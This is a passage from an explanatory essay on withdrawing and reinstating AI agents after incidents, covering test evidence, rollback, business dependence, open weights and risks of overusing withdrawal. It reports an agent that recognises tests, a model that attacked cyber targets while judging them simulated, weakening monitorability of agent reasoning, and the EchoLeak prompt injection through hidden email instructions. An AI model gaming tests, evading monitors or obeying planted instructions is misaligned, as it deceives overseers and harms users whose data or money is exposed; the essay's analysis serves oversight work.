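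Passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent has been repaired if a faulty agent can recognise the test. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is still faulty, and a repaired agent always passes. If a faulty agent passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to 9%. If a faulty agent recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 47%.

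A company should not be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that its agent knew it was being tested. During UK AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

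For the same reason, a reviewer should rely more on real work than on staged tests. The agent could spend a few weeks drafting real orders while people approve them, then regain its rights at 30 firms, and later at all 300. The provider could also make safety depend less on the model by having ordinary software reject any order without an approval number from the firm. The agent then could not place an unauthorised order even if it misread a quote.

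Monitoring an agent closely after it returns to service would also help, but may become less dependable. Companies typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let such a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

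### Actions that outlast the agent

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which engineers can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which they can reverse only in part. According to Waghmare and Sufi, restoring an earlier state exactly requires a full record of it, the authority to put it back, and assurance that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message, for example, can't be fully undone once someone has read it.

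Reversing an action can do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased work a colleague had added later. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits to be resolved later. A company that restores last night's database after an agent's mistake could likewise lose the records of this morning's legitimate sales.

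There is little research on withdrawing AI agents after an incident. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found any rollback mechanism in only 27.

Chan and colleagues suggest preventing actions that nobody can undo, or paying compensation for them. They also warn that easy reversals could make providers and customers careless, because whoever runs the reversal system would bear the cost of their mistakes. Insurance premiums and deductibles could shift part of that cost back to providers and customers. The robotaxi cases also suggest withdrawing an agent sooner when its actions are hard to reverse. An agent that drafts reports can keep working while engineers investigate a complaint, but one that sends payments abroad should probably stop first.

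### Businesses that depend on the agent

A robotaxi passenger can usually take another car, but a firm that has handed its purchasing to an agent may no longer have staff who know how to do the purchasing themselves. In the example, a full shutdown means five extra hours of work a day for each firm, which is tolerable for a short time. A shutdown could do much more harm to a hospital that uses an agent to order medicines.

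O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. They fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. They recommend contracts that permit emergency restrictions and make exceptions to guarantees of continuous service. These contracts would also require critical customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. A developer could also keep the model available to a short list of critical customers after cutting off everyone else.

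These measures cost money, and customers have to rehearse a fallback for it to work. But the measures make withdrawal easier, because a provider that knows its customers can cope for a day without its agents has less reason to delay.

Returning to an older version can also cause problems, as version 7's double payments show. It may have security holes that attackers have since learned about, or may not work with tools that customers have updated. A provider should therefore keep testing at least one earlier version after replacing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider also withdraw earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

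### Downloaded models and hidden failures

Most of this design fails if customers run a model on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are largely unenforceable once a developer has released a model's weights.

Other companies can still refuse to deal with the agent. An agent needs banks, shops and websites to do most of its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that these services could ask for an agent's identifier and check that its certificate is still valid. A service could also give agents a separate channel and close it during an emergency while people keep using the normal website.

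These controls would not stop every agent, because an agent that can use an ordinary website can pretend to be a person. Chan and colleagues accept that agent channels may miss some agents. For the most important actions, such as large payments, checking the customer's identity may work better than checking the software.

AI agents' failures are also harder for outsiders to see than robotaxis' failures. A passer-by can film a robotaxi in a work zone, but only the firm and its supplier may see an agent's unauthorised order, and neither knows whether it has happened elsewhere. Even a published failure can be hard to understand. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information did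 not explain exactly why the assistant had followed the instructions, or give outsiders enough detail to judge how well the fix worked.

They propose giving investigators secure access to complete logs and, after serious incidents, to the model itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that people and agents who deal with a faulty agent could also report it, although other agents could flood the reporting system with convincing false reports. Supplier reports would have helped in the purchasing example, since the supplier with the renewal quotes might have noticed a sudden run of orders before any single customer did.

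### Overuse, and an advantage for large firms

People who can withdraw agents quickly can also do so for bad reasons. Officials may want to look tough after a widely reported mistake, or to hurt a company they dislike. Some people suspected the second motive when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. A provider might also withdraw agents from a customer that competes with it. Safety teams can overreact without bad motives, because their superiors are more likely to blame them for an incident than for an unnecessary stop.

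Rules could reduce overuse of emergency withdrawals by making each one expire after a few days unless a reviewer renewed it, and by requiring whoever ordered it to state the trigger and explain why a narrower measure would not have worked. Publishing the number of withdrawals that reviewers overturned would show whether someone was using the power too freely. Under these limits, an agent would sometimes return to service too early, so the reviewer should be able to extend a withdrawal when the possible harm is severe.

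The design could also favour large firms. A start-up with five employees may be unable to keep someone on duty all night, store complete logs or maintain an old version, all of which a company with thousands of engineers can do. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could profit from an identifier system that does not recognise its competitors' agents, and that a poor system might be hard to replace once widely adopted.

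Certificates don't guarantee quality either. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without making the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. A regulator that relied on certificates would have to check the certifiers too.

Lighter requirements for less dangerous agents would ease the burden on small firms. An agent that only reads documents does not need an engineer on call overnight. Small providers could also share an emergency team or get one through their insurer. Open standards would make it harder for one company to shut out others.

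Leaving withdrawal entirely to companies may be no fairer to small or careful ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that withdraws a risky model may lose customers to a competitor that keeps a similar one running. If the same triggers for withdrawal applied to both, the careful company would have less to lose by withdrawing its model.
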